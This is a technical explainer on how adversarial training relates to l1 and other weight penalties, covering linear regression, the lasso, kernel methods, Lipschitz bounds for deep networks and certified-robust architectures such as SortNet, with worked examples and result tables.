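The l1 penalty shrinks the weights (usually called coefficients in regression) and sets some to exactly zero, so the lasso also selects which inputs the model uses. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared l2 norm, shrinks the coefficients but rarely makes any zero.

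### The closed form for adversarial training

As with classifiers, an attacker with budget *ε* can move the prediction by at most *ε*‖*w*‖₁. In regression a prediction can be wrong in either direction, so the attacker pushes it further to whichever side of *y* it is already on. The absolute residual then grows by exactly *ε*‖*w*‖₁. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write the adversarial cost as

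$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\epsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2 .$$

This objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) develops specialised solvers for it. Papers on regression usually write *δ* for the budget and *β* for the coefficients.

If the residual is 2, the budget 0.1 and the l1 norm 3, the attack raises the residual to 2.3 and the cost from 4 to 5.29. Expanding the square shows where the extra 1.29 comes from. With *r*ᵢ for the residuals, the adversarial cost is

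$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^2\;+\;2\epsilon\|w\|_1\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|r_i|\;+\;\epsilon^2\|w\|_1^2 .$$

In the example the three terms are 4, 1.2 and 0.09. The same attack adds 6.09 to the squared error when the residual is 10, but only 0.09 when it is 0. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, note that the last term matters little when the budget is small. Without that term, the objective looks like the lasso, with 2*ε* times the mean absolute residual in place of the fixed *λ*. Adversarial training therefore penalises a model more heavily the worse it fits.

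### When the solutions coincide

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the lasso and l-infinity adversarial training on the Diabetes data, a standard test set for the lasso. It has ten measurements for each of 442 patients (age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum values), and the task is to predict how far the disease has progressed a year later. They plotted each coefficient against the lasso penalty or the adversarial budget. The curves for the two methods were almost indistinguishable, and both methods set coefficients to exactly zero.

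The explanation is that the mean absolute residual can stay constant while the coefficients change. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that it does under three conditions:

- Every outcome *y*ᵢ is zero or positive.
- Each input has been centred, so that its values sum to zero over the training set.
- The coefficients are small enough that no prediction can exceed the true outcome. It suffices that ‖*w*‖₁ is at most *y*ᵢ divided by the largest absolute input value of example *i*, for every *i*.

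The third condition makes every residual non-negative, so the absolute-value signs can go. The residuals then add up to the sum of the outcomes minus the sum of the predictions, and the predictions sum to zero because the inputs do. The mean absolute residual is simply the mean outcome, *ȳ*, whatever the coefficients are. Adversarial training then has the same solution as a lasso with

$$\lambda = 2\epsilon\bar{y}+2\epsilon^2\|\hat w\|_1 ,$$

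where *ŵ* is the solution itself. Because *ŵ* appears on the right, nobody can compute the matching *λ* before solving one of the two problems.

The third condition is strict, and a single patient with an outcome near zero can violate it. Ribeiro and colleagues also show that the solutions are approximately those of a similar penalised problem when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, even if some outcomes are negative. Outside these cases, the two methods can give different models. The lasso trades the mean squared residual against the l1 norm, while adversarial training also depends on the mean absolute residual, so its solution may not be a lasso solution for any *λ*.

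### All coefficients at zero, and exact fits

With a large enough budget, adversarial training gives up on the inputs altogether. Ribeiro and colleagues show that all coefficients are zero exactly when

$$\epsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\max_j\big|\sum_i x_{ij}\,y_i\big|}{\sum_i|y_i|},$$

where *x*ᵢⱼ is the value of input *j* in example *i*. The lasso has a similar cut-off, which is 2/*N* times the numerator. Recording the outcome in grams instead of kilograms would multiply the lasso's cut-off by 1,000 but leave the adversarial one unchanged, since *ε* measures changes in the inputs.

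The methods differ more when the budget is small and there are more inputs than examples. Many coefficient vectors then usually fit the training data perfectly. Adversarial training returns the one with the smallest l1 norm for every budget up to a positive threshold, whereas the lasso only approaches it as *λ* shrinks to zero.

To see why, start from the perfect fit and let small residuals open up in exchange for a smaller norm. In the lasso, tiny residuals cost almost nothing because the loss squares them, so the exchange pays for any positive *λ*. In adversarial training, the middle term of the expanded cost charges for them in proportion to their size. The charge is 2*ε*‖*w*‖₁ times the mean absolute residual, while lowering the norm by an amount *Δ* saves about 2*ε*²‖*w*‖₁*Δ*. The exchange pays only if *εΔ* is larger than the mean absolute residual, and for a small enough *ε* it never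 is. The threshold is

$$\bar\epsilon=\frac{1}{N\max_i|\alpha_i|},$$

where |*α*ᵢ| is the rate at which the smallest possible norm would fall if the model could miss example *i* by a small amount.

The simplest case has one example with one input, *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. The lasso's coefficient is 1 − *λ*/2, which falls to zero as *λ* rises to 2. The adversarially trained coefficient is 1 for every budget below 1 and 0 for every budget above 1. With larger data sets, there is generally a range of budgets where the model changes gradually between an exact fit and all-zero coefficients, but the switch to an exact fit is still abrupt. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop suddenly at the predicted threshold.

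All budgets below the threshold produce the same model, so training with a tiny budget gives as much robustness as training at *ε̄*. Ribeiro and colleagues also show that an attack on new data raises this model's root-mean-square error by at most the test budget divided by *ε̄*, times the square root of the adversarial training cost at *ε̄*. In their experiments, the threshold grew relative to the typical size of an input vector as they added inputs. This favours models with many inputs, provided that the norm being minimized matches the attack. When l-infinity attacks are used against the perfect fit with the smallest l2 norm, the corresponding bound gets worse with the square root of the number of inputs.

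### Choosing the budget without knowing the noise

Statisticians use the lasso mainly to predict well from noisy data, with no attacker in mind. Suppose that each outcome is *w*\*·*x*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ, where *w*\* is the true coefficient vector and *e*ᵢ is noise. By chance, some inputs will correlate with the noise, and the penalty has to be strong enough to stop the model from exploiting this. Ribeiro and colleagues compare two guarantees on prediction error, which hold when

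$$\lambda>\frac{3}{N}\max_j\Big|\sum_i x_{ij}e_i\Big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon>\frac{3\max_j\big|\sum_i x_{ij}e_i\big|}{\sum_i|e_i|} .$$

The first condition is for the lasso and the second is for adversarial training. If the noise doubles, the lasso needs twice the *λ*, so choosing *λ* well requires an estimate of the noise level. In the second condition, the noise appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its scale cancels. This happens because the residuals are mostly noise near the true coefficients, so the effective penalty in the expanded cost function, 2*ε* times the mean absolute residual, scales with the noise automatically.

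If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ* and the *d* inputs have values no larger than *M*, the lasso needs *λ* proportional to *Mσ*√(log *d* / *N*), and adversarial training needs *ε* proportional to *M*√(log *d* / *N*). The resulting error bounds are of the same order.

The noise is still unknown in practice, but only its direction matters, so Ribeiro and colleagues replaced it with random numbers. They tested this method by predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genotype. Adversarial training with the resulting budget performed about as well as a lasso whose *λ* they had chosen by cross-validation, which means fitting the model for many values of *λ* and testing each on held-out data.

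The theory is more useful for deciding how *ε* should shrink as the data grows than for choosing its size. For inputs with a root-mean-square size of at most 1, Xie and Huo give a value of √(log *d* / *N*) times a constant between 5 and 6. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 inputs, this is about half the typical size of an input. If the outcome depended equally on twenty independent inputs, an *ε* that large would set every coefficient to zero.

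### The square-root lasso and robust regression

An earlier method, the square-root lasso, was also designed to work without knowledge of the noise level. It minimises the root-mean-square residual plus *ε*‖*w*‖₁. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, point out that the square-root lasso solves the same constrained problem as the lasso. The two methods therefore produce the same set of models as their penalties vary, but they match penalty values to models differently.

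The square-root lasso also has an attacker behind it. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, whose theorem on support vector machines came up earlier, proved a related result in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008). Picture the training data as a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement. The attacker may alter each column, for instance all the blood pressures, by a list of changes whose l2 norm is at most *c*. Changing column *j* changes the list of residuals by at most *c*|*w*ⱼ| in length. The attacker can line up the changes from all the columns with the existing residuals, so the worst-case length is

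$$\|y-Xw\|_2+c\|w\|_1 ,$$

where *X* is the table of inputs. With *c* = *ε*√*N*, this is the square-root lasso's cost multiplied by √*N*. Adversarial training instead limits the changes row by row, so every patient's measurements can move by up to *ε* and the attacker cannot save up changes for a few patients.

Squaring the square-root lasso's objective leaves its solution unchanged and makes it easy to compare with the lasso and adversarial training. The squared objective and adversarial training share the term *ε*²‖*w*‖₁², which the lasso lacks. Otherwise, the three objectives differ only in the factor that multiplies the l1 norm.

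| Method | Factor multiplying the l1 norm | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | *λ* | the square-root lasso's, for a matching *ε* |
| Square-root lasso | 2*ε* × root-mean-square residual | limited for each input across all examples |
| Adversarial training | 2*ε* × mean absolute residual | limited for each example separately |

The root-mean-square residual is never smaller than the mean absolute residual, so at the same *ε* the square-root lasso's objective is at least as high. For normally distributed residuals, the mean absolute value is about 80% of the root mean square.

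Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, place the square-root lasso and adversarial training at opposite ends of one family. The attacker chooses a separate budget *t*ᵢ for each example, and the average of the budgets' *p*th powers may not exceed *εᵖ*. At *p* = 2 the worst case is the squared objective of the square-root lasso. As *p* grows, the attacker can concentrate less of the budget on a few examples, and in the limit every example has the same budget *ε*, as in adversarial training. Stefansson and colleagues prove that *ε* can be chosen without knowing the noise level throughout the family, and that all its members have the same kinds of solution at very small and very large budgets. Below *p* = 2 the worst case is infinite, because the squared loss grows faster than the *p*th power of the distance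 an example moves. This rules out the average-distance budget (*p* = 1) that gave logistic regression its ordinary l1 penalty.

### Convergence rates and the choice of variables

The guarantees above make no assumption about how many inputs matter, and their bound on the squared prediction error falls only as 1/√*N*. Xie and Huo obtain a faster rate for adversarial training when only *s* of the *d* true coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are not too close to being linear combinations of one another. The bound is then proportional to *s* log *d* / *N*. The lasso and the square-root lasso achieve the same rate, and no method can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case over such sparse problems.

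Identifying which inputs matter is harder. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2025) studies attack budgets that shrink as 1/*N^γ* with a fixed number of inputs. The probability that an irrelevant input gets a coefficient of exactly zero stays above zero as *N* grows only when *γ* = 1/2. If the budget shrinks faster, the effect of the attack vanishes, and if it shrinks more slowly, a systematic error dominates. Even with *γ* = 1/2, the probability of selecting the wrong set of inputs does not fall to zero as *N* grows.

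Their remedy has two steps, modelled on an existing variant of the lasso:

1. Fit an ordinary regression with no attacker.
2. Train adversarially, but allow input *j* to move by up to *ε* divided by the absolute value of its coefficient from the first step.

Inputs that looked irrelevant in the first step get a very large budget, which heavily penalizes any weight on them. Xie and Huo prove that this adaptive version selects the right inputs with probability tending to 1. They tested it on artificial data with ten inputs, of which only three mattered. The table gives the l2 distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

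| Training | *N* = 100 | *N* = 400 | *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, *ε* = 1/*N*^(1/3) | 0.567 | 0.460 | 0.242 |
| Adversarial, *ε* = 1/√*N* | 0.241 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Adversarial, *ε* = 1/*N* | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.030 |
| Adaptive, *ε* = 1/*N*^(2/3) | 0.161 | 0.059 | 0.025 |

With 100 examples, the nearly unperturbed model (*ε* = 1/*N*) was the most accurate, and the adaptive version was the most accurate only with more data. A budget of 1/√*N*, which can recover zero coefficients, gave lower accuracy than 1/*N* at all three sample sizes. The adaptive version is more a statistical tool than a defence, because its budgets depend on the fitted coefficients and not on what an attacker could do.

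The same caution applies to every budget that shrinks with *N*, since a real attacker does not become weaker when the defender collects more data. With a fixed budget, adversarial training stays biased however large *N* becomes. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2020) shows for l2 attacks that when examples greatly outnumber input variables, the learned coefficients converge to the most robust ones. These differ from the true coefficients, so the error on clean data stays above its minimum.

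### Adding a penalty to adversarial training

When the attacker's strength fixes *ε*, a separate norm penalty gives the defender a second setting to adjust. This penalty matters most when data are scarce. Xing and colleagues analyse linear regression in which the number of inputs grows much faster than the number of examples. Under l2 adversarial training, the loss on the training data tends to zero, but the loss under attack on new data tends to that of a model with all coefficients at zero. Adding an l1 penalty fixes this if the true coefficients are sparse enough, and the estimates then converge to the most robust coefficients. The paper also reports a similar failure for l-infinity attacks when *ε* is small, and the l1 penalty helps there too.

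The exact-fit threshold *ε̄* helps explain this failure, because a budget below it has no influence on the model. In most of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, *ε̄* rose with the number of inputs, so a fixed budget can fall below the threshold just because the data have more inputs. A penalty outside the square still shrinks the coefficients when the residuals reach zero, so it can prevent an exact fit at any budget.

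Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, show that fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even on noiseless data. They trained ridge regression without any attack and tested it under l2 perturbations that leave the true outcome unchanged. The best positive penalty gave a lower error under attack than the perfect fit with the smallest l2 norm, even with many more inputs than examples. A ridge penalty shrinks both the useful part of the coefficient vector, which points along the true one, and the useless part, which is at right angles to it. On clean data, errors in the two parts count equally. The attacker can exploit only the useless part, so under attack it is worth losing some of the useful part to shrink the useless part.

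Donhauser and colleagues found the same benefit in logistic regression trained against l-infinity attacks, with 1,000 examples, 8,000 inputs and an attack budget of 0.1. Either a ridge penalty or early stopping reduced errors with and without an attack. They conjecture that the ridge penalty works here by making the solution sparser, which lowers its l1 norm relative to its l2 norm. In their simulations, the ratio of the two norms closely tracked the error under attack. They did not test an l1 penalty, which would act on the l1 norm directly.

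They left adversarially trained regression out of their analysis because, they said, l2 adversarial training prevents exact fitting. A later theorem by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that this is true only above the threshold. Below it, the model fits the original data exactly, but the training loss stays positive because the attacker can still change every prediction.

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) gives some experimental support for the benefit of an l1 penalty in classification. It reports a test with linear classifiers on the MNIST digits, using a deliberately small training set. As the l1 penalty added to adversarial training grew, the gap between training and test error under attack narrowed. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a lower test error, since a strong enough penalty also raises the training error.

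In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026) compare test errors directly by deriving the exact limiting error of adversarially trained linear classifiers on normally distributed data. They use penalties of the form *λ*∑|*w*ⱼ|*ʳ*, where *r* = 1 is the l1 penalty and *r* = 2 is ridge, and tune *λ* separately for each. Against l-infinity attacks, l1 does better than ridge when there are few examples relative to inputs and the attack budget is large. With no attack, they expect ridge to be best for such data. As the budget grows, the best *r* moves smoothly from 2 to 1, so at intermediate budgets a penalty between the two beats both. The l1 penalty, which is dual to l-infinity attacks, is therefore the best choice only when attacks are strong. For weaker attacks, ordinary prediction error still makes up much of the total, and the best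 penalty for reducing it depends on the data.

### Kernel methods

Kernel regression is the regression counterpart of the kernel machines described earlier, and it often uses infinitely many transformed features. Finding the worst perturbation of the input is generally intractable. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker perturb the transformed features instead, as Xu and colleagues did for classifiers, and this restores the closed form. The cost of an example is

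$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\epsilon\|f\|\big)^2 ,$$

where ‖*f*‖ is the norm that the kernel assigns to the function *f*. This is an upper bound on the harm from any input perturbation that moves the features by no more than *ε*. The norm behaves like an l2 norm, so the counterpart among penalties is kernel ridge regression, not the lasso. An l1-like sum appears only in an extension that combines several kernels, where the cost contains the sum of the norms of the separate parts.

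The advantage in choosing *ε* remains when the norm changes. With a default budget proportional to 1/√*N*, the method predicted about as well as kernel ridge regression tuned by cross-validation. Ribeiro and colleagues also attacked models trained on the Abalone data, a standard regression benchmark. The scores below are *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean.

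| Training | No attack | l-infinity attack, 0.01 | l-infinity attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.52 | −0.16 |
| Perturbed features, default budget | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Perturbed features, budget 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Perturbed inputs, l-infinity | 0.57 | 0.52 | −0.11 |

The default budget gave some protection without lowering clean accuracy, and the larger one lowered the clean score by a third but gave much better results under the strong attack. Training on perturbed inputs hardly helped. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimise. The scores fit that explanation, because the input-trained model is so close to kernel ridge in every column that its training seems to have changed little.

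## Deep networks: what a penalty on the weights can guarantee

The linear formula still holds within each layer of a deep network, and applying it layer by layer gives an upper limit on how far an attack can move the output. This limit is always valid, but it can be many times larger than the change an attack can actually cause.

### From one layer to the whole network

Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, using one row of the layer's weight matrix, and then usually applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. If each input changes by at most *ε*, a unit's weighted sum changes by at most *ε* times the l1 norm of its row, by the linear formula. ReLU never enlarges a change, so no unit's output changes by more than *ε* times the largest row norm. That largest norm is the Lipschitz constant of the layer's weighted sums for l-infinity perturbations.

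The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so the constants multiply. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove this rule for any chain of functions. For a network with weight matrices *W*₁ to *W*ₙ, the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$K=\prod_{l=1}^{n}\;\max_i \|\text{row } i \text{ of } W_l\|_1 .$$

As for linear classifiers with several classes, the last layer enters the certificate through the correct class's row minus the rival's row. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, certify an image of class *i* by checking that, for every rival *j*,

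$$f_i(x)-f_j(x)\;>\;\epsilon\,k_{ij},$$

where *f* stands for the class scores and *k*ᵢⱼ is the computed limit on the Lipschitz constant of their difference.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, *h*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), which are the scores for classes A and B. The rows of hidden-layer weights have l1 norms of 3 and 2, so the first layer contributes the larger norm, 3, as its factor. The difference between the scores has weights (1, −1) on the hidden units, which contributes a factor of 2, so *k* = 3 × 2 = 6. At the input (1, 0.2), the scores are 1.8 and 1.2. Class A leads by 0.6, so the prediction is safe for any budget below 0.6/6 = 0.1.

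The true radius is twice as large. Both hidden units are active near this input, so the lead equals (2*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *x*₁ − 2*x*₂. These weights have an l1 norm of 3, and an attacker needs a budget of 0.2 to reach a tie, at (0.8, 0.4).

The certificate is too cautious because it allows for *h*₁ to fall by 3*ε* while *h*₂ rises by 3*ε*. But *h*₂ can rise by only 2*ε*, since its row is smaller than the largest one. The two changes also can't both reach their limits, because the largest fall in *h*₁ requires lowering *x*₁ and the largest rise in *h*₂ requires raising it. More generally, as Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, the product is calculated as if the most sensitive directions of successive layers lined up perfectly, which is unlikely, and it leaves out the effect of the ReLUs.

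Despite this slack, the product can be used in training as the l1 norm was for logistic regression. Barsbey and colleagues show that the average logistic loss of a two-class network under attack exceeds its ordinary loss by at most *ε* times an upper limit on its Lipschitz constant. Adding *ε* times the product to the training loss therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The slack in this bound comes from both the product and the shape of the loss, which was the only source of slack for a linear model.

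As with linear models, the scale of the weights doesn't indicate how robust the network is. Galloway and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor rescales the scores without changing any prediction. With ten layers, halving every weight divides the scores by 1,024. The product of the layers' norms shrinks by the same factor, so the certified radius doesn't change.

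### The sum of the weights and the largest row

An ordinary l1 weight penalty on a layer amounts to adding up its row norms, but the certificate depends only on the largest one. The sum can never be smaller than the largest row, so it is also a valid limit on the layer's constant, but a penalty on it can push training the wrong way. Here are two possible layers with 100 inputs and 100 units:

| Layer | Sum of all weights | Largest row norm |
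|---|---|---|
| Every weight is 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Four rows have weights of 0.05, the rest are zero | 20 | 5 |

The sum falls to a fifth in the second layer, although an attacker can now move a unit's output five times as far.

The two penalties also act on different weights. A penalty on the sum pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength, so it mainly controls how many weights the layer uses. A penalty on the largest row pulls only on the weights in that row, until another row becomes the largest, so it evens out the rows and limits the worst amplification.

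Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 doesn't change the network's function. It also doesn't change the product of the largest row norms, but it generally changes the sum of all the weights.

### What a network with a small product cannot compute

The product can be a loose bound even for a very simple function. A network can compute |*x*| by adding two hidden units, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). Moving *x* by *ε* changes |*x*| by at most *ε*, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Each hidden row has a norm of 1 and the output row, (1, 1), has a norm of 2, so the product is 2. That would be the right constant if both hidden units could rise together, but one of them is always off.

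Huster and colleagues prove that the product for |*x*| is at least 2, however the weights are arranged and however many layers the network has. Their theorem concerns the slope of the output along a straight line through the input space, where each input coordinate changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. In any ReLU network whose product is *K*, the sizes of all the changes in slope along the line, plus the absolute slopes at its two far ends, add up to at most 2*K*. For |*x*|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and the absolute slope at each end is 1. The total is 4, so *K* must be at least 2.

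The proof follows the total through the network:

1. Each input coordinate has a constant slope of at most 1 along the line, so its total is at most 2.
2. A weighted sum has a total no larger than the l1 norm of its weights times the largest total among its inputs.
3. ReLU never increases the total. If it flattens part of the function, the slope changes this adds are no larger than those it removes, once the end slopes count as well.
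4. Each layer therefore multiplies the total by at most its largest row norm, and the output's total is at most 2*K*.

The gap widens with every turn in the function. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turns has a true constant of 1 but a total of 20, so any ReLU network that computes it has a product of at least 10. The certified radius is then at most a tenth of what the true constant would justify. Huster and colleagues' extreme case is the sine function, whose slope never exceeds 1 but which has infinitely many turns, so no finite product is enough to approximate it arbitrarily closely. If a classifier needs many turns to separate its classes, a penalty on the product makes the data harder to fit.

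The images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are generally far enough apart to allow much better certificates. If images from different classes are always more than a distance *c* apart, Huster and colleagues show that some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/*c* classifies all of them correctly under any perturbation smaller than *c*/2. For 95% of the MNIST digits, the nearest image of another digit is at least 0.98 away in l-infinity distance, which allows a radius of 0.49. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the distance is 0.392 and the radius is 0.196, or about 50/255. The function in the proof measures distances to stored examples and would probably do badly on new images. But it shows that a function with a small Lipschitz constant can separate the data, so at least part of the difficulty lies in the networks and in how researchers bound them.

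Small row norms also restrict the true constant. Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, study networks with *L* layers in which no row has an l1 norm above *B*. They ask such a network to fit *n* random points in *d* dimensions, with labels that have nothing to do with the points' positions. With high probability, its l-infinity Lipschitz constant is at least a fixed number times

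$$\frac{1}{(2B)^{L}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\log(2d)}} .$$

More data makes robust fitting harder, because points with opposite labels are closer together. Extra layers relax the limit exponentially when *B* is above 1/2, so depth should help. The theorem is about random points and gives no figure for real images, which are much more orderly.

### Penalised networks on MNIST

Huster and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on the MNIST digits. As a penalty, they added the product of its two largest row norms, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. At first, the penalty let them certify the network against larger perturbations. As they increased it, accuracy on clean images fell, and the certified region eventually stopped growing while still far smaller than the distances between the digits would allow.

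The same thing happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting. Extra layers barely improved the certificates, although deeper networks could in theory do better. The l-infinity penalty also became hard to optimise as layers were added, possibly because it acts on only one row per layer at a time. A version for l2 attacks trained more easily in deep networks but improved only slightly on the shallow one.

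Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier tried a penalty on the sum of the weights, and based their claim that *λ* must be smaller than *ε* on the results. They used maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and penalised the first layer. A coefficient of 0.0025 was already too large, because the network got stuck misclassifying more than 5% of the training digits. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but gave no regularisation benefit.

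Adversarial training worked with *ε* = 0.25, a hundred times the l1 coefficient that had proved too large. Training on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM-attacked digits cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly reduced the error on clean digits.

The size of the sum helps explain why such a small coefficient could do damage. Suppose that the first layer has 1,000 rows, each with an l1 norm of 1. A coefficient of 0.0025 then adds 2.5 to the loss. A network that gives all ten digits the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3. Setting the weights to zero would therefore give a lower total loss than keeping them, even though an attacker could move each weighted sum by no more than *ε*.

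Galloway and colleagues object that this is a single, thinly described trial. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report the penalised network's architecture, depth or training time, and it is unclear whether they combined the penalty with adversarial training. The only figure they gave was training-set error, which does not measure robustness. The objection is fair, and the trial also provides little evidence about penalties on the largest row. But Huster and colleagues' better-documented tests support the same conclusion, because their penalty also caused underfitting before it produced strong guarantees. Neither experiment compares a penalised network with an adversarially trained one on the same measure of robustness.

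### Bounding two layers together

One way to get better guarantees from the same network is to compute a tighter bound. For networks with one hidden layer, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang developed a method that Huster and colleagues call the paired-layer approach. Once it is fixed which hidden units are on, the network is linear, and the l1 norm of its combined weights gives the exact effect of an attack. The paired-layer bound is the largest such norm over all on/off patterns:

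$$k=\max_{s}\;\|w\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_1\|_1 .$$

Here *w* holds the output weights, and *s* has a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

In the two-input network above, the combined weights are (2, −1) if only *h*₁ is on, (−1, −1) if only *h*₂ is on, and (1, −2) if both are on. Their ℓ₁ norms are 3, 2 and 3, so the bound is 3 and the certified radius doubles to its true value of 0.2. For |*x*|, the combined weight is 1, −1 or 0, and the bound is exactly 1.

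A layer with 500 hidden units has 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns, too many to check each one. Raghunathan and colleagues used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to compute an upper limit on the maximum. Huster and colleagues closely reproduced their MNIST results and found that penalising this bound gave better certificates than penalising the product. Along one line through the input space, the trained network's slope varied by more than 2*k*, which is impossible for a network whose product is *k*. This suggests that the tighter bound allowed the network to learn functions that the product penalty ruled out.

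The paired-layer bound can still be loose, because it includes patterns of active units that no input can produce. For example, the function ReLU(*x* − 1) − ReLU(−*x* − 1) is flat between −1 and 1 and has a slope of 1 on either side. Its true constant is 1, but the bound is 2 because it includes the slope with both hidden units on, which would require *x* to be above 1 and below −1 at once. The error can be arbitrarily large for functions with many turns. Verifiers that use interval bounds exclude some impossible patterns because they cover only the region around one image.

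### Networks with a constant of 1 by design

Another approach is to change the network so that its Lipschitz constant is 1 whatever its weights are. Limiting every row norm to 1 achieves this in an ordinary network, but *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that it severely restricts what the network can do. The paper tests this on Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, such as logical OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. Any two different inputs are a distance of 1 apart, so a classifier with a certified radius of 1/2 always exists. But for some data sets labelled by OR of *d* inputs, no ordinary network with row norms limited to 1 can certify a radius above 1/(2*d*). If *d* is 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, this limit is about 0.0006.

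If a weighted sum gives *d* inputs equal weight and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, switching one input from 0 to 1 moves the sum by only 1/*d*. The same switch moves the maximum of the inputs from 0 to 1 if the others are all 0, even though the maximum also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The restriction comes from the l1 limit on the weighted sums. Replacing ReLU with another activation function that acts on one value at a time and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 does not help, because the theorem holds for all such functions.

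Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replace the weighted sum altogether. Each unit in their network measures the l-infinity distance between its input and a stored vector *w*, and adds a constant *b*:

$$u(x)=\|x-w\|_\infty+b .$$

If every coordinate of *x* moves by at most *ε*, the distance changes by at most *ε*, whatever *w* is. Every layer, and therefore the whole network, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each class score can move by at most *ε*, so the correct class's margin over any other class can shrink by at most 2*ε*, and the prediction is safe if the margin starts above 2*ε*. Computing the certificate takes one ordinary prediction.

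These units can also compute a maximum. If every entry of *w* is the same large negative number, the largest distance equals the largest input plus a constant, which *b* can cancel. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that two layers of such units can represent any Boolean function. Training is harder, because only the coordinate that determines the distance receives a gradient. Zhang, Cai and colleagues address this with a smoothed gradient.

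Zhang, Jiang and colleagues introduced SortNet, which brings back the weighted sum but applies it to sorted values. Each unit adds its own constants to its inputs, applies an activation function, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum of them, using weights with an l1 norm of at most 1. Sorting does not amplify a perturbation, because if every value moves by at most *ε*, so does the largest, the second largest and so on. A unit can put all its weight on the largest value, and so compute a maximum, or spread it over several values.

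Sorting in every unit would be slow, so the practical version uses weights that shrink by a constant factor *ρ* from each sorted value to the next, which makes it possible to train without sorting. During training, each unit keeps each of its inputs with probability 1 − *ρ* and takes the largest of those that remain. On average, this gives exactly the weighted sum of the sorted values.

The table shows certified accuracy from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' comparison. GroupSort is an earlier design that keeps ordinary layers with limited row norms but sorts pairs of values between layers. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The distance networks, and SortNet on TinyImageNet, have a small ordinary network on top.

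| Network | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupSort | 2.0% | not given | not given |
| l-infinity-distance network (2021) | 93.09% | 35.42% | 16.31% |
| SortNet | 93.40% | 40.39% | 18.18% |
| Best ordinary network with interval-based training | 93.10% | 34.97% | 17.64% |

On CIFAR-10, SortNet classified 41.50% of the test images correctly under a PGD attack with 100 steps. Its true robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 is therefore between 40.39% and 41.50%, an unusually narrow range. But its accuracy on clean images was only 54.84%. At the smaller budget of 2/255, an ordinary network with a much slower verifier had a higher certified accuracy than SortNet, 60.5% against 56.94%. These figures date from 2022, when SortNet held the record in several of the tests, and it may rank differently against later methods.

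### When sparse weights help robustness

Engineers also use l1 penalties to make networks sparse, because a network with many zero weights can be smaller and faster. Whether it is also more robust depends on how many nonzero weights it has and where they are.

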